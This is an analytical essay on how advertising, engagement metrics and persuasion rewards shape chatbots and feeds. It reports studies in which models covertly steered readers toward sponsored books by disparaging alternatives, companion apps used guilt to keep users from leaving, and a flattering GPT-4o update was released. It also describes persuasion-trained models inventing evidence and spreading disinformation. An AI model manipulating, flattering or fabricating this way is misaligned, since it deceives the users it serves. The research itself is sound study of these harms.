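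Most of OpenAI's rivals also make money from advertising. Microsoft shows ads in Copilot, Amazon in its shopping assistant Rufus, and Google in the AI answers it adds to search. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see across its apps. Kopp looked at nine companies and found that seven, including Snap and xAI, were confirmed or likely to be showing ads in AI chats, using those chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a campaign announcing that ads were coming to AI but not to its chatbot, Claude.

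In April 2026 Goutbeek found no major provider that put paid content inside the answers themselves. The reason is probably not technical, since *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) addresses how to place ads within an answer, for instance by following a New York holiday plan as it moves from sights to hotels to transport. An experiment with e-books suggests how much influence companies may be giving up by holding back.

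### The sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

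One version of the assistant put a sponsored book first in its row of recommendations but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored book. A third did the same, but with a "Sponsored" label on the book and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some titles. The last had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

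Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
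| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade, plus label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books at the top of a search page did almost nothing, since someone choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat didn't help much either, and the difference of 4.4 percentage points could easily be chance. But instructing the models to persuade raised the rate to nearly three times the search page's, with similar results across all five models.

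The label and warning lowered the rate by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, on different people. Still, more than half of those who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books chose one of those books.

The models' tactics suggest why the label did so little. It marked only the sponsored book, but the lukewarm descriptions of the other four were also part of the advertisement. The models praised the sponsored book and tailored the pitch to the reader, and they also added warnings to their descriptions of the other books or described them flatly. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. The two tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were the ones that made the alternatives look worse. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation,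 so this doesn't prove that making the alternatives look worse caused the choice.

Unlike the covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested, this one didn't have to find a chance to bring up its subject, because everyone had come to choose a book. Readers didn't have to give up an opinion. The sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to what they had asked for, so they lost little by choosing it. They chose on the spot, which left no time for the effect to fade.

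Participants also had very little at stake. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead, and more than 60% in every group took the dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot, participants almost always took $2 when offered it. Salvi and colleagues point out that people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and take this as a sign of "genuine conviction". That seems generous, because if most people would swap their book for a dollar, they can't have felt strongly about it, whoever recommended it. Someone choosing a mortgage would presumably read the flat descriptions more carefully.

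When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, 3.2 points in the neutral chat group, and hardly at all in the search page group. People seem to mind steering more when it comes from something they have been talking to.

The experiment also shows who would pay for this kind of persuasion. The researchers had expected the chat versions to make more people keep their book, but the assistant changed only which book people took, not how many wanted one. A shop that earns the same on every title would gain nothing, but a publisher would gain a good deal and might share the proceeds with the shop. If publishers paid $1 for each sponsored choice, 100 shoppers would bring in about $27 with neutral descriptions and $61 with persuasion. The gap would probably be smaller for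 real purchases, but an operator that keeps its ads out of its answers is still likely giving up money.

Models will also steer people towards worse deals. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, when mildly instructed to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it was about twice the price. The paper also found that a short request from the user, such as asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two of OpenAI's. But people have to suspect something before they will make such a request, and only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive book assistant noticed any bias.

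### When the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a companion app before they leave, which gives the app a good moment for persuasion. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chatbot conversations. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

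The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying goodbye, and the researchers collected 1,200 replies. In 37% of cases the app used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, or were written as though the companion could physically hold the user back. The simulated users had chatted with their companions for only a few minutes, so the figure may differ for someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

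De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion and got either a manipulative farewell or an ordinary one. The researchers measured how long people stayed after saying goodbye, and how many messages and words they wrote. The manipulative farewells increased this activity by up to 14 times, though the baseline was probably low, since most people who get a polite goodbye have little reason to keep typing.

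People stayed out of curiosity or to object angrily, not because they were enjoying themselves. An app that measures engagement by counting messages will count "stop trying to guilt me" the same as an affectionate message.

In the last experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it. People also felt more manipulated and thought the company was more exposed to legal action. Needy and coercive messages had the worst effects. People who say they will quit an app don't always do it, so the real losses could be smaller.

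Whether such a farewell is profitable depends on how the app makes money. An app that sells ads can show more of them during the extra ten minutes and earn money from them right away. A subscription app earns nothing from the extra minutes, pays for the computing, and may lose a customer at the end of the month. Curiosity hooks seem better for either kind of business because they hold people's attention while causing less resentment. But an operator that tracks only time spent will see the gain immediately and may never connect it with a cancellation three weeks later.

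### Whether advertising corrupts advice

Goutbeek thinks advertising will do to chatbots what it did to social media. In his account, a company spends investors' money on an excellent free product and attracts a huge audience. It then has to earn the money back, so it turns to advertisers, who want attention and precise targeting. The product gets worse for its users, and how much worse depends on how hard it is to leave. People stayed on Facebook because their friends were there. Chatbot users don't have that reason to stay, so Goutbeek expects companies to use emotional attachment to keep them.

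Goutbeek has some evidence that attachment works this way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had grown fond of it protested, and the company restored it within days. Replika, a companion app, removed erotic roleplay and then reversed the decision after users grieved as if they had lost a partner. He also cites a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which a relationship-oriented AI increased attachment. Participants who were assigned more frequent use wanted to use AI more but reported no better well-being.

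But none of this evidence shows that advertising was the cause. Replika sells subscriptions, and OpenAI both released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and restored GPT-4o before ChatGPT had any ads. Companies can want devoted customers without having advertisers. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have a financial reason to keep people using them whether they earn money from subscriptions, purchases or ads. Goutbeek therefore draws too sharp a contrast between advertising and subscriptions, though advertising does add a reason to steer what people buy, which a flat fee does not.

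Advertising also pays for something. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built an economic model of a company that sells several plans and decides how good each one is, how many ads it carries and what it costs. In simplified form, a plan is worth

$$\theta\, g(q,\alpha) - T$$

to a user, where $q$ is the quality the company supplies, $\alpha$ the amount of advertising, $g$ the quality that remains useful once ads have got in the way, $T$ the price and $\theta$ how much this user cares about quality. Ads lower $g$, because people trust the answers less or hold back details that the assistant needs. In one survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of American users said that ads would make them less willing to use personalised features.

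In this model, ads let some people get a useful service that they could not get under subscriptions alone. People on middle plans with some ads are worse off. So are people on the best plan, even though they never see an ad, because a worse middle plan gives them less reason to switch down and lets the company charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave users better off than either a ban or no limit, since a ban also removes the money that pays for the free service. The company in their model has no competitors, however, so the model can't show whether customers would leave for a more honest rival.

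OpenAI says that it puts trust ahead of revenue, and competition gives it commercial reasons to mean it. People who ask a chatbot for advice can easily switch to another one, and most of OpenAI's income still comes from customers who pay it directly. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay that the security expert Bruce Schneier co-wrote in early 2026, is mostly a warning about advertising, but it accepts that companies selling premium plans will need to earn trust. Goutbeek also concedes that users' ability to switch restrains the companies.

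Some of OpenAI's behaviour fits this view. In December 2025, under pressure to improve ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed the advertising project so that staff could work on the product, according to PPC Land. The need to compete took priority over advertising for about two months. Anthropic has won many business customers without selling ads, although businesses may simply like its models for coding. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The company did its own checks about six weeks into an American pilot, but the result is plausible for labelled ads that sit below an answer. The neutral chat in the book experiment suggests that ads of this kind may not change many decisions either.

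Users can only leave over something they notice, though. If a chatbot shows an enchilada kit under a recipe, they can decide whether they mind, but they can't tell when it has deliberately given a rival product a dull description. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their persuasion, only about 15% of participants sensed any bias, yet participants still chose sponsored options much more often than those in the neutral chat. Participants in the chat groups also rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page. A company that quietly broke its own rule could therefore earn more from advertisers for some time before its customers had any reason to switch.

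## How engagement and user approval become the training target

Operators that sell subscriptions, ads or companion extras usually want retention, meaning that people keep coming back. To pursue it, a company picks a proxy it can measure within days, such as the share of users who open the app again the next day. It uses that proxy as a reward during training or to compare finished versions in an A/B test. Then it releases the version that scores best and builds the next one from it. The test matters as much as the reward, because a company can keep engagement out of training and still end up with a clingy chatbot if it makes ten versions that differ slightly in tone and releases whichever one brings the most people back.

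Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, each on 1,000 people who have fallen out with a friend and were in the wrong. The blunt version tells them to apologise, and 550 open the app the next day and 400 make up with their friend. The flattering version tells them they did nothing wrong, and 620 open the app the next day but only 250 make up. The company measures only return visits, so it chooses the flattering version for its 7-percentage-point lead, even if nobody there wants or knows about the harm to friendships. If it gave that version to 10 million people in the same position, 700,000 more would come back the next day and 1.5 million fewer would make up with their friends than with the blunt version.

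The company would have to follow up with people for weeks to measure their friendships. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, call this a credit-assignment problem. The outcomes that matter come late and are hard to trace to any one reply. Developers train on approval instead because signs of it come with almost every message. Anderson and colleagues think retention targets and usage-based pricing make this worse.

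### Thirty points for a comment

Social media companies built systems like this long before chatbots became popular. For each user and each post, a ranking program predicts how likely the user is to like the post, share it, comment on it and so on. In simplified form, it combines these predictions into one score,

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n,$$

where $p_1$ is the predicted chance of one action, such as a like, and $w_1$ is the number of points the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

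In 2018, Facebook drastically changed the points system it used to rank posts. Its users had been liking, commenting and resharing less, and in December 2017 the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", according to internal documents described by the CNN reporter Metz. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that staff also feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The company didn't see these motives as conflicting, and an employee said in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

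Under Facebook's new system, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. If the program gave a photo of a friend's dog a 40% chance of a like from you and a 1% chance of a significant comment, the photo would score 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A post insulting your home town might have a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reshare without text and a 6% chance of a significant comment, so it would score 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.05. Facebook also adjusted the points for how well people knew each other, which would favor the friend's photo, but the weights didn't distinguish furious comments from kind ones.

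Publishers soon noticed the effects of the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

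Politicians have reasons to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, so these estimates deserve some caution. But they point to a problem an ordinary A/B test would miss. If publishers and parties post angrier material, users in both test groups see it, so comparing the groups won't reveal the change.

The change mostly worked for the business. In tests in August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful, but many said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

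Facebook's data scientists then proposed removing a boost for posts that the program predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for health and civic information in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely on one condition, which Anna Stepanov, who led the team, recorded: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI, its meaningful social interactions score, as a sign of healthy use, but now staff couldn't make the feed healthier if doing so significantly lowered the score.

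Facebook kept changing the weights. By September 2020, a reaction emoji was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021, the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues checked how well Twitter's engagement ranking matches what people want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

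The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets, but also slightly happier. Overall, they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but when the tweets were about politics, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18.

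Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. It held their attention much better than it satisfied them, at least by their own account. They did slightly prefer ranked tweets overall, so engagement was a weak guide to what they wanted, though it was misleading on politics.

Ranking by what people say they want has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so a company that could choose from millions might do better. But it would need many more users to say what they want, which they rarely do.

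### Switching the feed on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed changes people's views over time, which reactions to ten tweets don't show. They randomly assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch did not detectably change which party they identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

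Switching X's feed algorithm off had no effect comparable to switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on the algorithmic feed start following conservative activists it shows them, and keep following them after leaving the feed. A company that tested its feed by turning the algorithm off for some users could therefore wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never influenced anyone. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram used this design and found no political effects. However, the estimate for switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had been avoiding X's default feed, so other users may respond differently.

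Companies may be able to make feeds less divisive without losing much engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five alternative rankings, including one that moved constructive posts up and another that added news from varied sources. On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X.

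Stray and colleagues conclude that such feeds needn't conflict with a business that depends on engagement. That seems right for X but a little too optimistic for the other two. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, which suggests that the original rankings gave them something they liked. Ranking by engagement doesn't always produce more engagement than a chronological feed, either. In the simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months.

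### Chips and salad

People spend time on posts they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has nearly emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. If the bowl had contained salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying that the guest wanted it gone.

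Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one tempts it. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app at all, and gets a chance to leave only when the impulsive self isn't tempted. In the simplest version of the model, an average visit is worth

$$N(v - W) - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the thoughtful self. Here $N$ is the average number of posts it wants to read, $v$ is the average value of each of them, $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one post takes, and $p$ is the chance that a post tempts the impulsive self. The user gains $v - W$ from each of the $N$ posts they came for. After that they scroll through another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, which waste their time.

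Say that $v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1. The table compares an app with two new versions of it.

| Version of the app | Posts per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($N = 10$, $p = 0.5$) | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting posts ($N = 10$, $p = 0.8$) | 14 | 1 |
| More posts worth reading ($N = 13$, $p = 0.5$) | 14 | 5.5 |

The new version with more tempting posts and the new version with better posts both lengthen the visit from 11 posts to 14, so an A/B test that measured only visit length would rate them equally. But the more tempting posts remove three quarters of the benefit to the user, while the better posts increase it.

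If the company raises $p$ further, from 0.8 to 0.85, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting. A user who anticipates this will stop opening the app. Engagement can therefore rise with each change and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users delete their accounts.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that people want whatever they click on. A charity that judged its chatbot by return visits could make the same mistake, so greed can't be the whole explanation for products that people regret using. Money still matters, because a company that sells ads alongside the three extra posts has less reason to find out how those posts affect its users.

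The model also counts only the wishes of the thoughtful self, and someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might disagree with that. But the idea applies fairly well to chatbots. The companion apps that hinted at a secret when a user said goodbye were appealing to impulse to keep the user talking.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Chatbot companies can also train directly on approval, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to existing reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

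Developers can end up rewarding flattery without deciding to, by giving users' clicks more weight in training. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on clicks gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the click reward counts a quarter as much as the main reward, the honest answer wins by 0.925 to 0.825. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

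Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose between finished versions of a ChatGPT update. Engineers had made many candidates, and the company tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety with some of its users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

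The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise users. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the update despite a specific warning about sycophancy.

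The testers had no measurements to weigh against the A/B test results. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks didn't measure it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

After OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, then withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It restored a version from March, which was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had complained were "too sycophant-y and annoying".

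The A/B test had suggested people liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. People may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of the hundredth, which a short test would miss. The complainers may also have been a minority. Some users remained devoted to GPT-4o, and about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day when OpenAI announced its retirement in early 2026, according to Fortune.

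### Usage targets and usefulness

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how OpenAI came to care about return visits. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, says this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

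In these accounts, OpenAI included thumbs-up clicks in the training reward and used return visits to help choose between finished versions. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained its models to bring people back, but choosing versions this way at every update can have much the same result.

OpenAI defends the measure by arguing that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since a programmer who comes back every morning has probably been getting code that works. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so discarding the clicks would lose information. Anderson and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences works well when they can judge the result immediately, as they can with code or a clear explanation. It works much worse for advice about a marriage, because the user rates the answer long before finding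 out whether it was good.

Very heavy use may be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how ChatGPT affects its users, partly by following 981 people for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because lonely or troubled people turn to it more.

### Advice that takes your side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophantic advice is, then tested whether people prefer it. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

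Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly gave each person a version that took their side or one that disapproved of what they had done.

People rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger when people read about a conflict and imagined being in it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

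The comparison probably exaggerates how much users would miss flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the disapproving version was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would hesitate to return to a friend who talked like that. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. A chatbot that said "I can see why you were hurt, but she had a point" might keep as many users as one that told them they were blameless.

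The lack of a neutral version also makes the effects on judgement harder to interpret. Some of the 25% gap may have come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves, rather than the sycophantic one making them surer. People also only said that they would use the chatbot again, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether they did.

Even a small preference for flattery matters if companies select for it repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode, trained and judged on long-term results such as less regret. Those who chose it would probably already want criticism, so it might do little for the users who most enjoy being told they are right.

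### Why keeping people is different from persuading them

Rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking sometimes favours the opposite behaviour from rewarding it for changing their minds. Imagine a campaign's chatbot talking to a voter who puts their chance of supporting a ballot measure at 30%. If the chatbot agrees with the voter's doubts, they chat for ten minutes and the voter finishes at 25%. If it argues for the measure, the voter leaves after three minutes but finishes at 36%. A reward for time spent would favour agreeing, while a reward for increasing support would favour arguing, which raises the voter's estimate by 6 percentage points instead of lowering it by 5.

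Sycophancy tends to push people further in the direction they were already going. A chatbot that agreed with everyone about a ballot measure might make supporters keener and opponents firmer without changing average support. That would be useless to a campaign trying to win over opponents, but it could help one seeking donations from its own supporters. A shop might also benefit if its chatbot told a customer already tempted by an expensive coat that they deserved it.

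In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, everyone read advice written by AI, but the researchers told some people that a human had written it. Those who knew it was AI-written trusted it less, rated it lower and were less inclined to ask the same source again. Yet the researchers found no sign that sycophantic advice affected their judgement of the conflict any less. An operator that looked only at approval and return visits would have concluded that the AI label made the advice less influential.

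The experiment on X is better evidence for a link, because the more engaging feed also changed people's political views. But a score made of predicted likes, replies and reshares doesn't include a political direction. Any shift in opinion depends on which posts happen to hold attention, so an operator can't rely on engagement to promote a particular view.

Engagement can help a chatbot persuade by raising the share of people it reaches; limited reach was one of the covert assistant's weaknesses in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Engagement may also build trust, since people trusted the sycophantic model more, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether that trust would help the model talk someone out of a belief. The operator would still have to tell or train the chatbot to persuade. A campaign that pays a contractor by the length of its chatbot's conversations may well get a chatbot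 that agrees with the other side's voters rather than trying to persuade them.

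## What models learn when they are rewarded for persuading

An operator can reward a model for changing people's minds rather than for holding their attention or winning their approval. Models trained this way become more persuasive, but they also make more things up because the reward doesn't depend on whether their claims are true.

Advertising companies already train models with rewards that come close to rewarding persuasion. Meta trained a language model to write Facebook ads by rewarding text that people were likely to click, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The researchers considered purchases the true goal, but purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. *RELATE* (2026) describes an ad-writing model whose reward does include the conversion rate, the share of viewers who go on to buy or sign up. An experiment that rewarded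 changes in belief directly is a useful starting point for understanding how such training affects a model's honesty.

### One round of training

In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, each game begins with a summary of a real trial and a list of evidence that only the prosecutor model can see. The prosecutor model writes an argument of about 500 words. The juror model reads it, replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. After three exchanges, the training program calculates a score by subtracting the starting probability from the last one. It has the prosecutor model attempt the same case several times and compares the scores.

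Suppose four attempts at a case move the juror model by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is 0.45, so the program adjusts the prosecutor model to make the last two attempts more likely, especially the fourth, and the first two less likely. If the fourth attempt did well by mentioning a witness who doesn't exist, the model becomes more likely to invent witnesses. Any honest reasoning in that attempt also becomes more likely, because the program has only one score for the whole conversation and can't separate the effects of its parts.

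### A surveillance video at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and kept 100 for testing. Two small Qwen models from Alibaba, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), played the prosecutor. A larger Qwen model played the juror. In some games the juror was neutral and started at a probability of 0.5. In others it was stubborn, started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

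Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the smaller prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one. The highest possible shift was 0.9, so the juror model ended up almost certain of guilt in nearly every case, presumably including some with weak evidence.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model told the juror about a handwritten note and a "public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. It also misdescribed where the bag had been and said the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Wei and colleagues class that last tactic as coercion because it dictates a belief without giving a reason.

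The prosecutor model's instructions included "Be honest about what you present." The juror model's instructions said that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". The juror's instruction seriously limits what the experiment can show about human audiences. It required the juror model to believe a surveillance video from before the First World War, which a person would probably question.

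By the end of training, the models invented facts in nearly every game with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games with the neutral one. They also fabricated more on tasks outside the training. When the same models played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a tired patient, they invented substantially more than they had before the courtroom training.

### Honest arguments also score well

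The reward favours persuasion, whether or not it is honest. Wei and colleagues searched 8,800 conversations for 42 persuasive tactics, of which they consider 31 acceptable and 11 dishonest or coercive. After they adjusted for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt, misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with belief shifts. Logical argument also did well, as did anchoring, which means offering an early reference point that colours later judgements.

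One likely reason the models invented so much is that the prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence. After presenting the best items, an honest prosecutor has little left to add, while a dishonest one can always invent another witness. A juror who keeps asking for more proof would use up the real evidence sooner, which fits the difference between the stubborn and neutral jurors. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

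Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. The researchers asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true. The models got worse at recognising these inventions as training went on, and they did worse when asked during a trial than outside the game. An operator therefore can't find out whether its chatbot has been truthful by asking it.

### Customers, voters and followers

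El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a similar test in settings closer to what operators do. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and chose one.

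The models were trained in two ways, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message. With text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. A customer's comment that a pitch never mentioned what the product was made of gives the model more to learn from than a vote alone.

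The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than its untrained version. The last two columns give the share of messages that contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two settings).

| Setting and model | Win rate against untrained version | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
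| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Small gains in popularity often came with proportionally larger rises in deception. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests, compared with an even 50%, while disinformation nearly tripled. Some of the changes were subtle. A post about a bombing in Quetta changed "at least 78" deaths to 80, and a sales pitch said a watch case had a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned.

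Percentage increases can make these changes sound bigger than they are. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14% in relative terms, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Over a million pitches, that would still mean some 3,200 more misleading ones. The paper's abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14%.

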